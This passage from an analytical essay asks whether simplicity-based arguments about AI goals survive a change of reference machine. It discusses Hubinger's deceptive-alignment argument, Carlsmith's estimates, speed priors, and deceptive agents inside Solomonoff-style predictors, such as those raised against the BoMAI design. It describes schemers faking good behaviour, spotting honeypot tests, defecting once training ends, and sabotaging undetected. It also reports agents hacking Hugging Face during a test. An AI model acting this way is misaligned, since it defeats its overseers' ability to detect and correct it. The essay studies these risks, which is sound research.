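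The theorem holds for every reference machine, since adding an interpreter of fixed length doesn't affect the limiting ratio. For the same reason, it can't settle close comparisons. When K is a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, or about 20 bits per weight. A lead of 250 bits corresponds to about 13 weights, and the theorem allows errors far larger than that. With the table size in Musat's proof, the stored program alone needs about 375,000 non-zero weights, 7.5 times as many as the formula gives. For a program of a trillion bits, it still needs about twice as many as the formula gives. Other table sizes might be more efficient, but asymptotic equality allows large differences at realistic sizes.

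The theorem also sets no time limit. The weight norm doesn't depend on the number of passes, so the 2^40 steps taken by g, the hypothesis from the earlier example, would not increase it. The overhead of Musat's simulation depends on whether we count passes or position updates. The network takes about one pass for each step of the simulated machine, so the overhead in passes is a constant factor. But the input grows by one position per pass, and each pass updates every position, so t steps require about t²/2 updates.

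Musat's result concerns only the network with the smallest possible norm, which training may never find. He shows that, in the limit of very complex tasks, the network that best trades off fitting the data against keeping its weights small compresses the data almost as well as the best program. This requires the strength of the weight decay to grow with the logarithm of the total description length.

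A link between small weights and short programs does not establish that random weights follow a simplicity prior. Musat considered ever larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability that the weights have a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever output anything. He leaves open whether networks of the first type could still produce a sensible prior over programs.

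### Circuit size in networks without loops

Circuit size seems to be the closest counterpart to weight norm for networks that never reuse a layer. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Its complexity measure is roughly the sum of each weight's size times its effect on the output. Jacot compares this measure with the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates the same function to a given accuracy.

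His main theorem applies to functions for which halving the error may require more than four times as many gates. The theorem bounds each measure in terms of the other but leaves a gap between the bounds. Translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so a circuit of 1,000 gates might end up with a million. If two functions fit the data equally well and need 1,000 and 100,000 gates, the theorem doesn't rule out that the network with the lowest complexity computes the larger one. Changing the gate set, by comparison, multiplied circuit size by only a small constant.

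Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only when a circuit's intermediate steps are very irregular, and he shows that the gap is much smaller for functions built from smooth steps. His measure also penalises sudden jumps in the output. A function that switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs few gates, but it doesn't satisfy the smoothness condition in his bounds. Like Musat, he proves nothing about whether training reaches the minimum.

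Jacot notes that circuit size and program length differ most when a program runs for a long time relative to its length. The 500-bit pseudorandom generator described earlier runs for 2^24 steps, or about 17 million. A circuit that carries out those steps one by one needs at least 2^24 gates, because it can't reuse a gate.

| Architecture | What the smallest weights correspond to | How closely | Price of a longer computation |
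|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified network in Mingard | Shortest OR of ANDs | Direct correspondence | Fixed depth, so no extra steps |
| ResNet in Jacot | Smallest circuit | Gates may be squared | More gates |
| Looped transformer in Musat | K / log₂ K | Ratio approaches 1 | None |

A hypothesis with a short program and a long running time could therefore have a high prior probability in a looped network and a negligible one in a ResNet. Someone who knows only that a system is a neural network with small weights doesn't know which of these measures applies.

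### Training a network on a chosen machine

Researchers can pick a machine and train a network to imitate its prior, instead of looking for the machine implicit in an architecture. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to train networks on data from universal machines. They ran random programs and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time, without seeing the programs. To keep this feasible, they limited program length, the number of steps and output length. Their target was therefore a Solomonoff prior with a hard time limit.

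If a network could represent this prior and its training algorithm could find it, then with unlimited data the network's predictions would converge to the prior's. Raising all the limits would then bring the predictions closer to Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about the network and the algorithm unrealistic. In their experiments, larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on the programs' outputs transferred what they had learned to other prediction tasks.

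Grau-Moya and colleagues also drew programs from a different distribution, because most random programs produce dull outputs. This gave 137 times as many interesting outputs. They proved that, without time limits and under mild conditions, such a change still gives a Solomonoff prior, but for a different universal machine. Deciding how to generate training data therefore also means choosing a reference machine. The network's architecture has its own bias, which matters when data are limited, but they did not analyze its effect theoretically.

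### What a small training error can become on another machine

A real network only approximates the prior it was trained on. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds how much this can increase prediction error, measured as the sum of squared differences between predicted and true probabilities. If sources are drawn from the training prior and the network's expected total log loss is at most η bits higher than the ideal predictor's, then the network's total error, averaged over that prior, is at most about 0.69η higher than the ideal predictor's.

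Now suppose we test the same network on sources drawn from the Solomonoff prior of another machine. Let c be the largest number of bits by which any source's complexity differs between the two machines. Li and Teng show that the extra error is at most of the order of

c + 4^c · η.

The factor 4^c comes from two places. A source can be c bits simpler on the new machine, which multiplies its weight by 2^c. The weights on each machine must also be rescaled to add up to 1, and the totals before rescaling can differ by another factor of 2^c.

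If c is 10, then 4^c is 1,048,576. The table gives the values of Li and Teng's bound, including its constants.

| Training error η, in bits | Extra error on the same machine, at most | Extra error on the other machine, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000007 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 941 |

Changing the reference machine adds only a small, fixed loss for an exact predictor, consistent with the invariance theorem, but it may add far more for a predictor that is off by a thousandth of a bit. Also, 10 bits is very short for an interpreter. If c is 200, the factor is about 10^120, so no achievable training error would make the bound useful.

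The factor of 4^c is a worst case, but errors can grow exponentially with c. Li and Teng construct a predictor that is almost ideal except on one rare source. Suppose the source always begins with a string to which the training prior gives a probability of 2^−20, and after that string the predictor guesses 50–50 for the next 1,000 predictions. This adds at most 1,000 · 2^−20, or about 0.001 bits, to the expected training loss, but on that source all 1,000 predictions are useless. A machine with the source built in could give it half of the prior weight, so the average error under that machine's prior would also be large.

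Time penalties weaken the bound further. If the weights followed S_Kt, a thousandfold slowdown would have the same effect as adding 10 bits to the interpreter, and the factor for c = 10 could rise from a million to a trillion. With a hard time limit, there may be no finite factor. A training prior that stops programs after 2^20 steps gives no weight to a source whose only short program takes 2^24 steps, unless some other permitted program generates the same data. Another machine might run that program within the limit and give the source substantial weight. Li and Teng's bound would then give no guarantee about how the network performs on that source, however small its training error.

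## Whether simplicity arguments about AI goals survive a change of machine

Some researchers use simplicity to predict what goals a trained network will have. In the best-known argument of this kind, the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger concludes that training will tend to produce schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. His conclusion relies on some goals having shorter descriptions than others, so it may depend on the machine for which the descriptions are written.

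### Hubinger's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers will eventually train models in environments so varied and demanding that only a model that fully understands what they want can do well.
2. A schemer with this understanding behaves in training exactly like a model that shares the developers' aims, so inductive bias decides which of them training produces.
3. Training ends up at roughly the simplest model that fits the data, whatever route it takes.
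4. Models that do equally well need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ in complexity only in their goals.
5. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme, while few goals make it behave well for the reasons its developers intended. The simplest goal that leads to scheming is therefore probably simpler than the simplest one that doesn't.

If all five are true, training will probably produce a schemer.

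Almost any long-term goal can give a model a reason to cooperate during training. For example, a model's goal might be to get as many gold coins as possible over all time. If it has learned that training changes models that behave badly, its best plan may be to do what the developers want for now and collect coins later. A model whose goal is to collect stamps or paperclips has the same reason to cooperate.

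The third premise is what Hubinger calls low path dependence. His evidence includes networks that do badly at arithmetic for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm. He also cites a finding by Mingard and others that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches particular solutions about as often as random weights that fit the data do. He leans only slightly towards this view, and he has a separate argument for the case where the path training takes does matter. That argument is about how easily training can turn one model into another. It doesn't use description length, so the choice of reference machine doesn't affect it.

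For the fourth premise, he splits a model into three parts:

complexity of the model ≈ complexity of its world model + complexity of its optimiser + complexity of its goal.

The world model is what the system knows about how things work, including its own training. The optimiser is the machinery that searches for actions that achieve a goal. If two models share the same world model and optimiser, these terms cancel when we subtract one model's complexity from the other's, leaving only the difference in complexity between their goals. Hubinger doubts that real models divide up this neatly, but he expects conclusions from the simplified picture to carry over to them.

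He then compares three kinds of model.

| Kind of model | What its goal has to specify |
|---|---|
| Wants what the developers want, for its own sake | The developers' whole objective |
| Wants to find out what the developers want and do it | Where to look for the objective, such as a particular person's instructions |
| Schemer | The simplest thing that anyone could want over the long term |

Hubinger argues that the first two descriptions get longer as the developers' objective becomes more complex, while the third stays the same length. For a complex enough objective, the schemer should therefore be the simplest of the three.

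He also gives a version of the argument based on counting models. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, 1,024 scheming goals that are each 10 bits longer than the intended goal together have the same weight as the intended goal. Schemers could therefore be more likely as a group even if the intended goal were simpler than any of theirs.

### Simple in what language?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments* (2023), distinguishes several meanings of "simple". Hubinger's official measure, which Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity, is the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm a network has learned, in a language such as Python. The choice of language can change that length by up to a constant, and Carlsmith says he doesn't know "when such constants might or might not matter" to an argument like this one.

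He prefers what he calls parameter simplicity, which is roughly how many of its parameters a network uses to implement the algorithm. This measure avoids the translation. It also plausibly explains why training would favour simplicity, because a model that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others and so can get more reward.

Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is likely. If any of a thousand townspeople may be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" starts out more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". If we call it simpler for that reason, then simpler hypotheses are more probable by definition. He suspects that the Levin bound, a theorem often cited in this area, has the same weakness. It limits the probability that random weights compute a function f to 2^−K(f), up to a constant that depends on the network.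 But anyone who knows the network's distribution can give short codes to the functions it makes likely, so the bound holds for every distribution over weights. This is close to Sterkenburg's point that every predictor favours what is simple in its own code. Carlsmith finds the experiments with Lempel–Ziv complexity more informative, since that measure doesn't come from the network.

Even if networks favour simple functions, the bias may not extend to goals. Hubinger thinks that simple models generalise well because real-world data follow a simplicity prior. This would explain why successful training methods favour simple beliefs about the world. But as Carlsmith notes, unless some form of moral realism is correct, there are no true goals for a model to discover. A simplicity bias in goals would then have to be a side effect of the bias in beliefs, just as someone who doesn't believe in moral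 facts might still prefer a simple morality. This is possible, but the success of simple theories in science is not evidence for it.

### A million parameters, or fifty

Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of how much a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. The first assumes that the model has to describe the goal's concepts from scratch. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

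However, a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to represent what its developers want in order to pretend to want it, as Hubinger's first premise implies. The concept therefore adds to the complexity of both models' world models. The models may still differ in how much complexity it takes to turn a concept they already have into a goal.

Carlsmith illustrates this with pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to represent than pleasure, but once a model has both concepts, "go for that" may be equally short for either. The lengths would differ only if some concepts were easier to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines a database in which the intended goal is item 12,634, the goal of earning reward in the current training episode is item 35,364, and some long-term goals that would motivate scheming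 are among the first 100 items.

Carlsmith doesn't calculate the lengths of these pointers, but the code described earlier, which writes a number n in 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits, gives 27 bits for the intended goal and 31 for reward. The scheming goal is among the first 100 items, so its pointer takes 1 to 13 bits, depending on its position. That is 14 to 26 bits shorter than the pointer to the intended goal.

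His second estimate is an upper limit on such a lead. If a model has 2^50 concepts (about a quadrillion), each can have its own 50-bit label, so the average pointer in an efficient code needn't be longer than 50 bits. If the simplest goal of a well-behaved model has a pointer of about average length, the schemer's pointer can be at most 50 bits shorter. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters in a model with a trillion.

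How much a 50-bit advantage matters depends on how training selects for simplicity. If simplicity matters because it frees up parameters, saving 50 out of a trillion makes little difference. But if the probability of a model halves with each extra bit, as in the Solomonoff prior, a 50-bit advantage makes the schemer about 10^15 times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training follows such a rule, and much of the disagreement about whether the advantage matters is over whether it does.

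The lead could also disappear for reasons unrelated to goals. Schemers have to reason about the value of reward and about when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith suggests this may take extra parameters. By his exchange rate, 51 extra parameters would cancel the largest lead he allows. Hubinger replies that a schemer works out what to do while it is running, using planning machinery that every capable model has, so the extra reasoning takes computing time instead of weights.

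### A 50-bit lead on another machine

Suppose the schemer is 50 bits simpler than the well-behaved model on machine U. The invariance theorem guarantees the same ranking on machine V only if the difference exceeds c_U + c_V, the combined length of the two interpreters. With the made-up interpreters of 300 and 200 bits, that threshold is 500 bits. Real interpreters don't lower the threshold, since Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck alone takes 829 bits.

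Counting schemers as a group doesn't make the argument less dependent on the machine. The limit on how much weight a program can lose to an interpreter is the same for a group of programs, so the odds between two groups can change by as much as the odds between two programs.

Hubinger describes alignment as "some number of bits underwater", meaning the extra selection developers would need to apply to get a well-behaved model. He thinks that 10 bits would be manageable and that 10,000 might require fundamentally different training methods, but he doesn't know which is closer to the truth. If we treat his two figures as leads in description length, we can compare them with Carlsmith's.

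| Schemer's lead on U | Origin of the figure | Possible lead on V, with a threshold of 500 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | Hubinger's manageable case | −490 to 510 |
| 26 bits | Largest lead in Carlsmith's database | −474 to 526 |
| 50 bits | Carlsmith's upper estimate | −450 to 550 |
| 10,000 bits | Hubinger's difficult case | 9,500 to 10,500 |

A negative number means that the well-behaved model is simpler on V. Only a lead of 10,000 bits is certain to survive.

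Hubinger's claim about increasingly complex objectives would survive too, if it were correct, because a fixed change of machine can't reverse a lead that grows without limit. But the lead grows without limit only if the well-behaved model has to spell out the objective in its goal. If the model can instead point to a concept in its world model, the length of the pointer depends on the number of concepts, not their complexity. Doubling the number of concepts adds about one bit to an average pointer. On Carlsmith's reasoning, a model would need about 2^500 concepts before its average pointer was 500 bits long, and no physical system could store that many.

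A simple change to the reference machine can reverse a lead of 50 bits. Suppose the scheming goal takes 1 bit and the intended goal takes 51. We then change the code for goals so that a 0 selects the intended goal and a 1 means that the old code follows. The intended goal now takes 1 bit, and every other goal becomes one bit longer, so the scheming goal takes 2. The same trick made the record of coin flips simple, but it is less contrived here. Developers train models on vast numbers of examples of helpful behaviour, and a network might well end up with something like a built-in instruction for it.

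### Why more training data may not help

The ranking's dependence on the machine matters more in Hubinger's argument because evidence can't correct the ranking. Both models earn the same reward on every training example, so the odds between them never change. More varied training doesn't change the odds either, because a schemer that understands what the developers want will also do it in the new situations.

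Hubinger illustrates the problem using a network that learns to sort shapes into two classes. In training, every shape of one kind is blue and every shape of the other kind is red. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both give perfect results, so nobody can tell from the training examples which rule the network has learned. When researchers test the network with the colours swapped, they find that it has learned to sort by colour. They do this without calculating which rule has the shorter description.

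The same kind of test would work on a schemer only if the schemer couldn't recognise it. Hubinger suggests giving models fake opportunities to misbehave, and expects this to catch some early schemers. If a schemer would misbehave in half of these tests, and the tests are independent, each pass is one bit of evidence against scheming, so 50 passes cancel a 50-bit lead. If it would misbehave in only one test in a thousand, about 35,000 passes are needed. Hubinger also warns that training a model to pass these tests may only make it more cautious.

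In practice, the two kinds of model may not earn exactly the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that rewards are often flawed. If a coding task gives full marks for passing a faulty test, a model that only wants to do what its developers intended will earn less than one that wants to pass. Schemers may also lose reward, for example by mistaking a test for a real opportunity. These differences accumulate over many training episodes and could outweigh a 50-bit lead in either direction. Simplicity can therefore decide only between models whose rewards are very nearly equal.

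### A shared world model and a single network

A defender of the argument could say that the 500-bit threshold is far too strict, because the invariance theorem has to cover any two programs and these two models are nearly the same program. They share a world model and an optimiser, and changing the machine will lengthen or shorten those parts equally for both. The change can therefore affect the comparison only through the description of the goal, whose length may not change much.

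This is a good reply, and the work of Ebtekar and colleagues on background knowledge supports it. When both machines could fetch interpreters from a shared catalogue, the earlier threshold fell from 500 bits to 66, or to 46 if the interpreters were near the front. A 50-bit lead would exceed the 46-bit threshold, but 50 bits is Carlsmith's upper limit, and the leads of 14 to 26 bits in his database would fall short of both thresholds. Those leads also come entirely from the order of concepts in the database. If the intended goal were item 5 and the scheming goal item 12,634, the intended goal would lead by 22 bits, although the model's knowledge would be the same. A shared world model therefore makes the ranking safe only if both machines also arrange it in the same way.

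The defender's second reply is that the ranking need not hold on every machine. Developers train a particular network, and its architecture, initial weights and training method determine which goals it favours, so other machines are irrelevant. This answers the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary.

It also takes away much of the evidence for the fifth premise. We judge that "gold coins" is simpler than "what the developers want" by how we would describe each in English or in code. To conclude that it is also simpler for the network, we have to apply that judgement to a different machine, and the invariance theorem is too weak to justify this for a difference of 50 bits. We also can't assume that networks agree with programming languages on particular cases. Parity takes a few lines of code, but it was among the most complex functions possible for the simplified network in Mingard's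 thesis. In Musat's looped transformers, 50 bits correspond to two or three weights, and the theorem that links weights to program length allows much larger errors.

Measuring the network's prior directly would settle the question, but existing measurements cover functions of a few input bits, and a goal is much harder to identify than a list of 128 outputs. Carlsmith is even less sure how much complexity it takes to turn a concept into a goal than how much it takes to represent the concept.

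### Whether networks are anything like Turing machines

The machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this way of reasoning altogether in 2024. They compared the counting version of the argument with one about overfitting, which is when a network fits its training data but fails on new data. Far more functions overfit than generalise, as the earlier count of seven-bit functions showed. If counting were a reliable guide, networks would almost always overfit. Because they usually don't, Belrose and Pope concluded that we can't learn anything from counting schemers either.

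Hubinger replied in the comments that they should have counted programs, not functions. He agrees that giving every function equal weight predicts overfitting, but he counts programs written as infinite strings of bits. A function with a short program fixes fewer of those bits, so many more strings implement it, and simple functions that generalise get more weight than functions that overfit. Bushnaq's prior over T-bit programs has the same property. Under these priors, the argument about overfitting fails, but the argument about schemers may still hold.

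Belrose replied that this made things worse. Training a network adjusts the numbers in a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching through Turing machines or circuits of different sizes. In her view, Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and priors based on circuit size are therefore irrelevant to networks.

Hubinger agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is a very inaccurate model of neural networks in some respects. He used it because it is easy to reason with, and because a formal framework can catch invalid reasoning, though not false assumptions. He said that restricting the framework to algorithms of a fixed size was easy, and that in his experience most such adjustments leave the conclusion unchanged. Belrose asked for an example and suggested using the known mathematics of very wide networks with random weights. Hubinger liked the suggestion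 but thought it would be hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties.

Belrose's objection goes too far if it means that a learner of fixed size can't favour short programs. Bushnaq's prior favours simple predictors although all its programs have the same length and time limit, and Mingard and colleagues measured a strong bias towards simple functions in networks of fixed size. But these results don't justify the comparison of goals. Hubinger remarks that most adjustments leave the conclusion unchanged, which amounts to saying that the ranking survives a change of machine. No theorem supports that for a lead of 50 bits, so he would have to show it for each adjustment separately.

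He has since put more hope in experiments than in theory. He pointed to one in which his team trained language models to reason deceptively and found that safety training didn't remove the behaviour from the larger models. Other commenters objected that the team had trained in the deception deliberately. The experiment shows that deceptive reasoning can persist once a model has it, but not that training would produce a scheming goal because such a goal is simple.

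### The same argument for different goals

More recent versions give simplicity a smaller role. In the model of Mallen and Shlegeris, a motivation gains influence if it causes behaviour that training rewards. Several types of motivation do this about equally well. One is to seek reward, or something closely tied to it. Another is to scheme, and a third is a patchwork of separate motives that together produce the right behaviour. To choose between them, Mallen and Shlegeris turn to what they call implicit priors, and these point in different directions:

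- Simplicity may favour both reward-seeking and scheming over a patchwork, because one general motive might take fewer parameters than many special ones.
- Counting favours schemers over reward-seekers, because there are many long-term goals.
- A schemer that never does anything in training except seek reward might turn into a reward-seeker, since it would be simpler to lose the unused parts.
- The intended motives might have a high prior because pretraining on human text and the developers' written specifications make them salient.

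They also note that writers on this subject usually mean the simplicity of a goal by itself, not the simplicity of all the weights involved in pursuing it. The two measures could easily rank the candidates differently. For example, a schemer's goal may be simple, but the whole model would be simpler without the parts that make it a schemer.

*Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. This intuition about simplicity supports a rival to scheming. Hubinger himself, with coauthors, has suggested that predicting the next word accurately is about as simple a goal as the simplest long-term ones. Carlsmith says he is confused about why next-word prediction should be much simpler than seeking reward in the current episode. It is hard to see how they could settle this without agreeing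 on a reference machine.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes a related objection using an old puzzle about a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint. Each method treats every possibility equally, and none is correct until we know how the chord was produced. Similarly, the result of giving equal weight to every goal depends on how we list the goals. Giving equal weight to every string of bits doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on which machine reads the strings.

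### What a strong simplicity bias would predict

Carlsmith points out that the argument also implies which goals schemers would have. If training selects very strongly for simple goals and the path training takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest long-term goal available, even one unrelated to its training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest, a model trained to collect gold coins would end up wanting to maximise hydrogen. He doubts this would happen, and in most stories about schemers, their goals are distorted versions of what they learned in training.

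A defender of simplicity arguments could plausibly say that concepts become simpler for a model as training makes them more important. But this would also make the intended goal and the goal of earning reward simpler, because training makes those more important than almost anything else.

A strong simplicity bias would also weaken the motive to scheme. A model has a reason to behave well in training only if doing so protects its goal. If training keeps replacing that goal with simpler ones, the model will lose it however well it behaves. Hubinger answers that the model might still behave well because it could turn out to be the one the inductive bias favours. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would expect this if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest.

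The little evidence available comes from models whose apparent aims were close to their training. Mallen and Shlegeris cite Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model that rarely schemed and, when it did, acted on values related to animal welfare or avoiding harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. That fits reward-seeking better than an unrelated goal like hydrogen. But this is a single incident with one company's models, in a setting where the score was their immediate task, and an agent with an unrelated long-term goal could have sought the same information to score well and stay in use.

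## Speed penalties and hypotheses that contain deceptive agents

If simplicity favours schemers, a penalty on computing time might favour honest models instead. A schemer has to do the same work as a well-behaved model and also work out why and when to deceive. The protection a time penalty gives depends on how time is counted, how steep the penalty is and what the reference machine can do quickly.

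### The extra work of deception

Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer may have to do and a model that isn't scheming doesn't. A schemer must conclude that behaving well in training serves its own goal. It must keep checking whether it is time to escape or take over, while people try to trap it with fake opportunities. If it also sabotages its developers' work while it waits, it has to avoid getting caught.

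He estimates the extra computation of the first kind for a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to cooperate takes at least ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation. By his earlier estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. He therefore guesses that the speed penalty for scheming outweighs its simplicity advantage. But he is unsure, because a model with memory might not have to repeat the decision, and other models might do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task. The effects of speed and simplicity could also both be too small to matter compared with other factors, such as when developers stop training.

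One percentage is of time and the other of parameters, so comparing them requires a conversion rate. At Levin complexity's rate of one bit per doubling of time, running 0.1 per cent longer adds about 0.0014 bits to the penalty, while a goal that is one bit simpler reduces it by 700 times as much. A schemer with the 26-bit lead from Carlsmith's database would lose that lead under S_Kt only if it ran 67 million times as long as the honest model. Carlsmith doesn't use this rate, since he is partly thinking of computation that could have earned more reward. But if training did follow S_Kt, the time penalty would hardly discourage scheming.

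An anonymous researcher argued in 2022 that a suitable mixture of speed and simplicity would favour honest models. The argument compares three designs:

- An honest model stores a description of a goal close to the one its developers intended and pursues it.
- A simple schemer stores only a very simple goal. In every episode, it works out again that it should cooperate, and what the developers want.
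- A fast schemer stores the developers' goal as well as its own, and switches to its own when it sees proof that training is over, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today.

The fast schemer is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest model, so a prior that penalizes both length and running time favors the honest model. The simple schemer is shorter but slower, so the result depends on how heavily the prior penalizes time relative to length. The researcher suspected that storing a fact usually adds a smaller penalty than working it out again, because a search has to consider many wrong candidates.

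This is not true under S_Kt. S_Kt penalises storing 26 bits about as much as a blind search through all 2^26 possibilities, if checking each one takes as long as the rest of the model's work. A schemer that can reason about what its developers want needs far fewer attempts, so S_Kt would favour working the bits out again over storing them.

The researcher also proposed a training method that works more like a hard limit. Developers would let a model run for only a few passes and slowly raise the number until it performed well. The honest model should succeed first, because the simple schemer has to do the honest model's work and more. This method doesn't need an exchange rate, but it fails if the model can store its plan in one episode and use it in the next. Each increase also has to be small enough that it doesn't admit both models at once.

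### From fast models to lookup tables

A steep time penalty causes a different problem, because the fastest way to answer a fixed set of training questions may be to store every answer. Hubinger (2022) points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough penalty produces a lookup table, which can't answer new questions.

A weaker penalty can cause similar failures. In Hubinger's example, a model learns to predict how balls bounce in a box. During training, most balls collide only with their neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of balls for collisions, but a faster one checks only neighbours. The faster program does well in training but fails once the balls mix.

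To avoid this, the prior also has to reward simplicity, which brings back the schemer's advantage. Hubinger therefore doubts that a speed penalty can solve the problem alone, though he thinks that favouring speed more would probably make models safer. He considers circuit size the most promising measure, because counting gates limits both description length and computation without anyone having to choose how to weigh one against the other. But he knows of no reason why its implicit weighting would be right for preventing deception.

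Whether a lookup table counts as fast also depends on the measure. If a table stores an answer to each of the roughly one million 20-bit questions, a program can find the right answer by halving the candidates 20 times. As a circuit, the table needs only about 20 levels of switches but about a million switches in total, so a penalty on depth barely affects it while a penalty on size counts heavily against it. Even under a depth penalty, the table can score worse than a simple rule. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* noted that a circuit that returns the last bit of the question has the same small depth however long the questions get.

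### Which time to count

*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) distinguishes between penalising a model's longest running time on any input and penalising its average running time. A penalty on the longest time lets a deceptive model scheme on easy questions, where it has time to spare, whereas a penalty on the average counts that extra time.

For example, suppose that 90 per cent of the training questions are easy. An honest model takes 100 steps on an easy question and 1,000 on a hard one. A schemer takes 150 steps on an easy question, because it spends 50 of them scheming, but only 990 on a hard one, because it has a slightly better method for hard questions. As a circuit, the honest model has a million gates and 1,000 levels. The schemer has 1,005,000 gates but only 990 levels, because it does its scheming alongside the main calculation.

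In the last row of the table, the schemer has a memory, so it spends 10,000 steps on a plan only once, stores the result and then answers easy questions in 100 steps.

| What the penalty counts | Honest model | Schemer | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time on any question | 1,000 steps | 990 steps | Schemer |
| Average time per question | 190 steps | 234 steps | Honest model |
| Circuit depth | 1,000 levels | 990 levels | Schemer |
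| Circuit size | 1,000,000 gates | 1,005,000 gates | Honest model |
| Total time for a million questions, with memory | 190 million steps | 189.01 million steps | Schemer |

An honest model that used the schemer's method for hard questions would do at least as well as the schemer on every measure. Colognese's argument for average time works only if training can find such a model, and he acknowledges that it may not.

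Changing the machine can reverse the ranking by average time as well. Simulating a random-access machine on a Turing machine can cube running times. If it does here, the averages become about 100.9 million steps for the honest model and 100.1 million for the schemer, so the schemer is faster. This happens because, after cubing, the hard questions, on which the schemer saves time, account for almost all of the average.

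### Agents inside a simplicity prior

Similar deception could arise in an ideal predictor that uses a simplicity prior, because some of its hypotheses may be programs that simulate agents. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls such an agent a daemon. It may predict well because it has realised that only good predictors survive. If circumstances change, it may start giving false predictions that serve its own goals.

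Such a program could be short. It might specify simple laws for an artificial world, run that world until intelligent life evolves, and read its predictions from a particular place in it. The inhabitants might work out that someone elsewhere is using a simplicity prior and that their world is one of the hypotheses. If they sent accurate predictions, that person would give their hypothesis more weight, and they could later use this trust to influence the person's actions. The program needs bits to specify the laws and the place to read from, but not for any knowledge of our world, because the inhabitants work that out themselves.

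The researcher Wei Dai compared this to programming a robot, stranded on an empty planet, to reach another star. A program that listed the solution to every problem the robot will meet would be very long. The shortest program is probably a general problem-solver that has some reason to leave.

Whether a program like this outranks an honest model depends on a finite difference in their lengths, which varies with the reference machine. A machine with our physics built in would favour the honest model, and one with the artificial world built in would favour the program containing the agents.

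A time penalty seems to help against programs that simulate evolution, because the simulation takes a huge number of steps. But a program could instead contain an intelligent agent from the start. Dai raised this possibility in 2019 in an online discussion with Christiano and Michael Cohen, who had proposed an AI design that relied on a speed penalty.

### BoMAI and running new code at full speed

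*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI works with a human operator in a sealed room and tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, so BoMAI should have no reason to seek power outside it. When BoMAI isn't exploring, it plans using only the most probable model of the world, so the ranking of hypotheses matters more than it would for a predictor that averages over them.

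In the version they discussed, each hypothesis was a Turing machine with a limit on its steps per episode. Longer descriptions lowered a hypothesis's weight, and each step the limit allowed multiplied the weight by β, a number less than 1. Dai worried that the top hypothesis might contain a superintelligent agent that would predict the operator accurately for a while and then manipulate them through BoMAI's messages.

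Cohen replied that such an agent would have to run some prediction algorithm and also plan its betrayal, so the algorithm alone would be faster. Dai answered that the agent might have a shorter description, because specifying something that can invent a good algorithm may take fewer bits than specifying the algorithm.

They then discussed how fast an agent could run an algorithm that it had just invented. Cohen thought it would be slow because the agent would have to interpret the algorithm, taking many steps to carry out each of its steps, whereas a Turing machine built for that algorithm would run it directly. He thought this was true of all computation, and that generality makes a system worse at each specific job.

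Christiano disagreed, arguing that if every hypothesis already runs on the same universal machine, a slightly longer program could let the agent write code for that machine and hand over control to that code with no slowdown. Dai pointed out that only some machines allow this. A language like C would not, for example, if it had no command to run text as code at the speed of an ordinary C program. Christiano accepted this, but added that a bug in a C program can let an attacker run any code at full speed.

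He also thought that the machine behind a speed prior should ideally run every other machine's programs without too much slowdown. Ordinary universality isn't enough, he said, because it requires only that the machine can run those programs, however slowly. He agreed that giving up fast execution would be fine if it made BoMAI safer. A machine with fast interpreters makes the prior less arbitrary, but it also helps a simulated agent run its new code.

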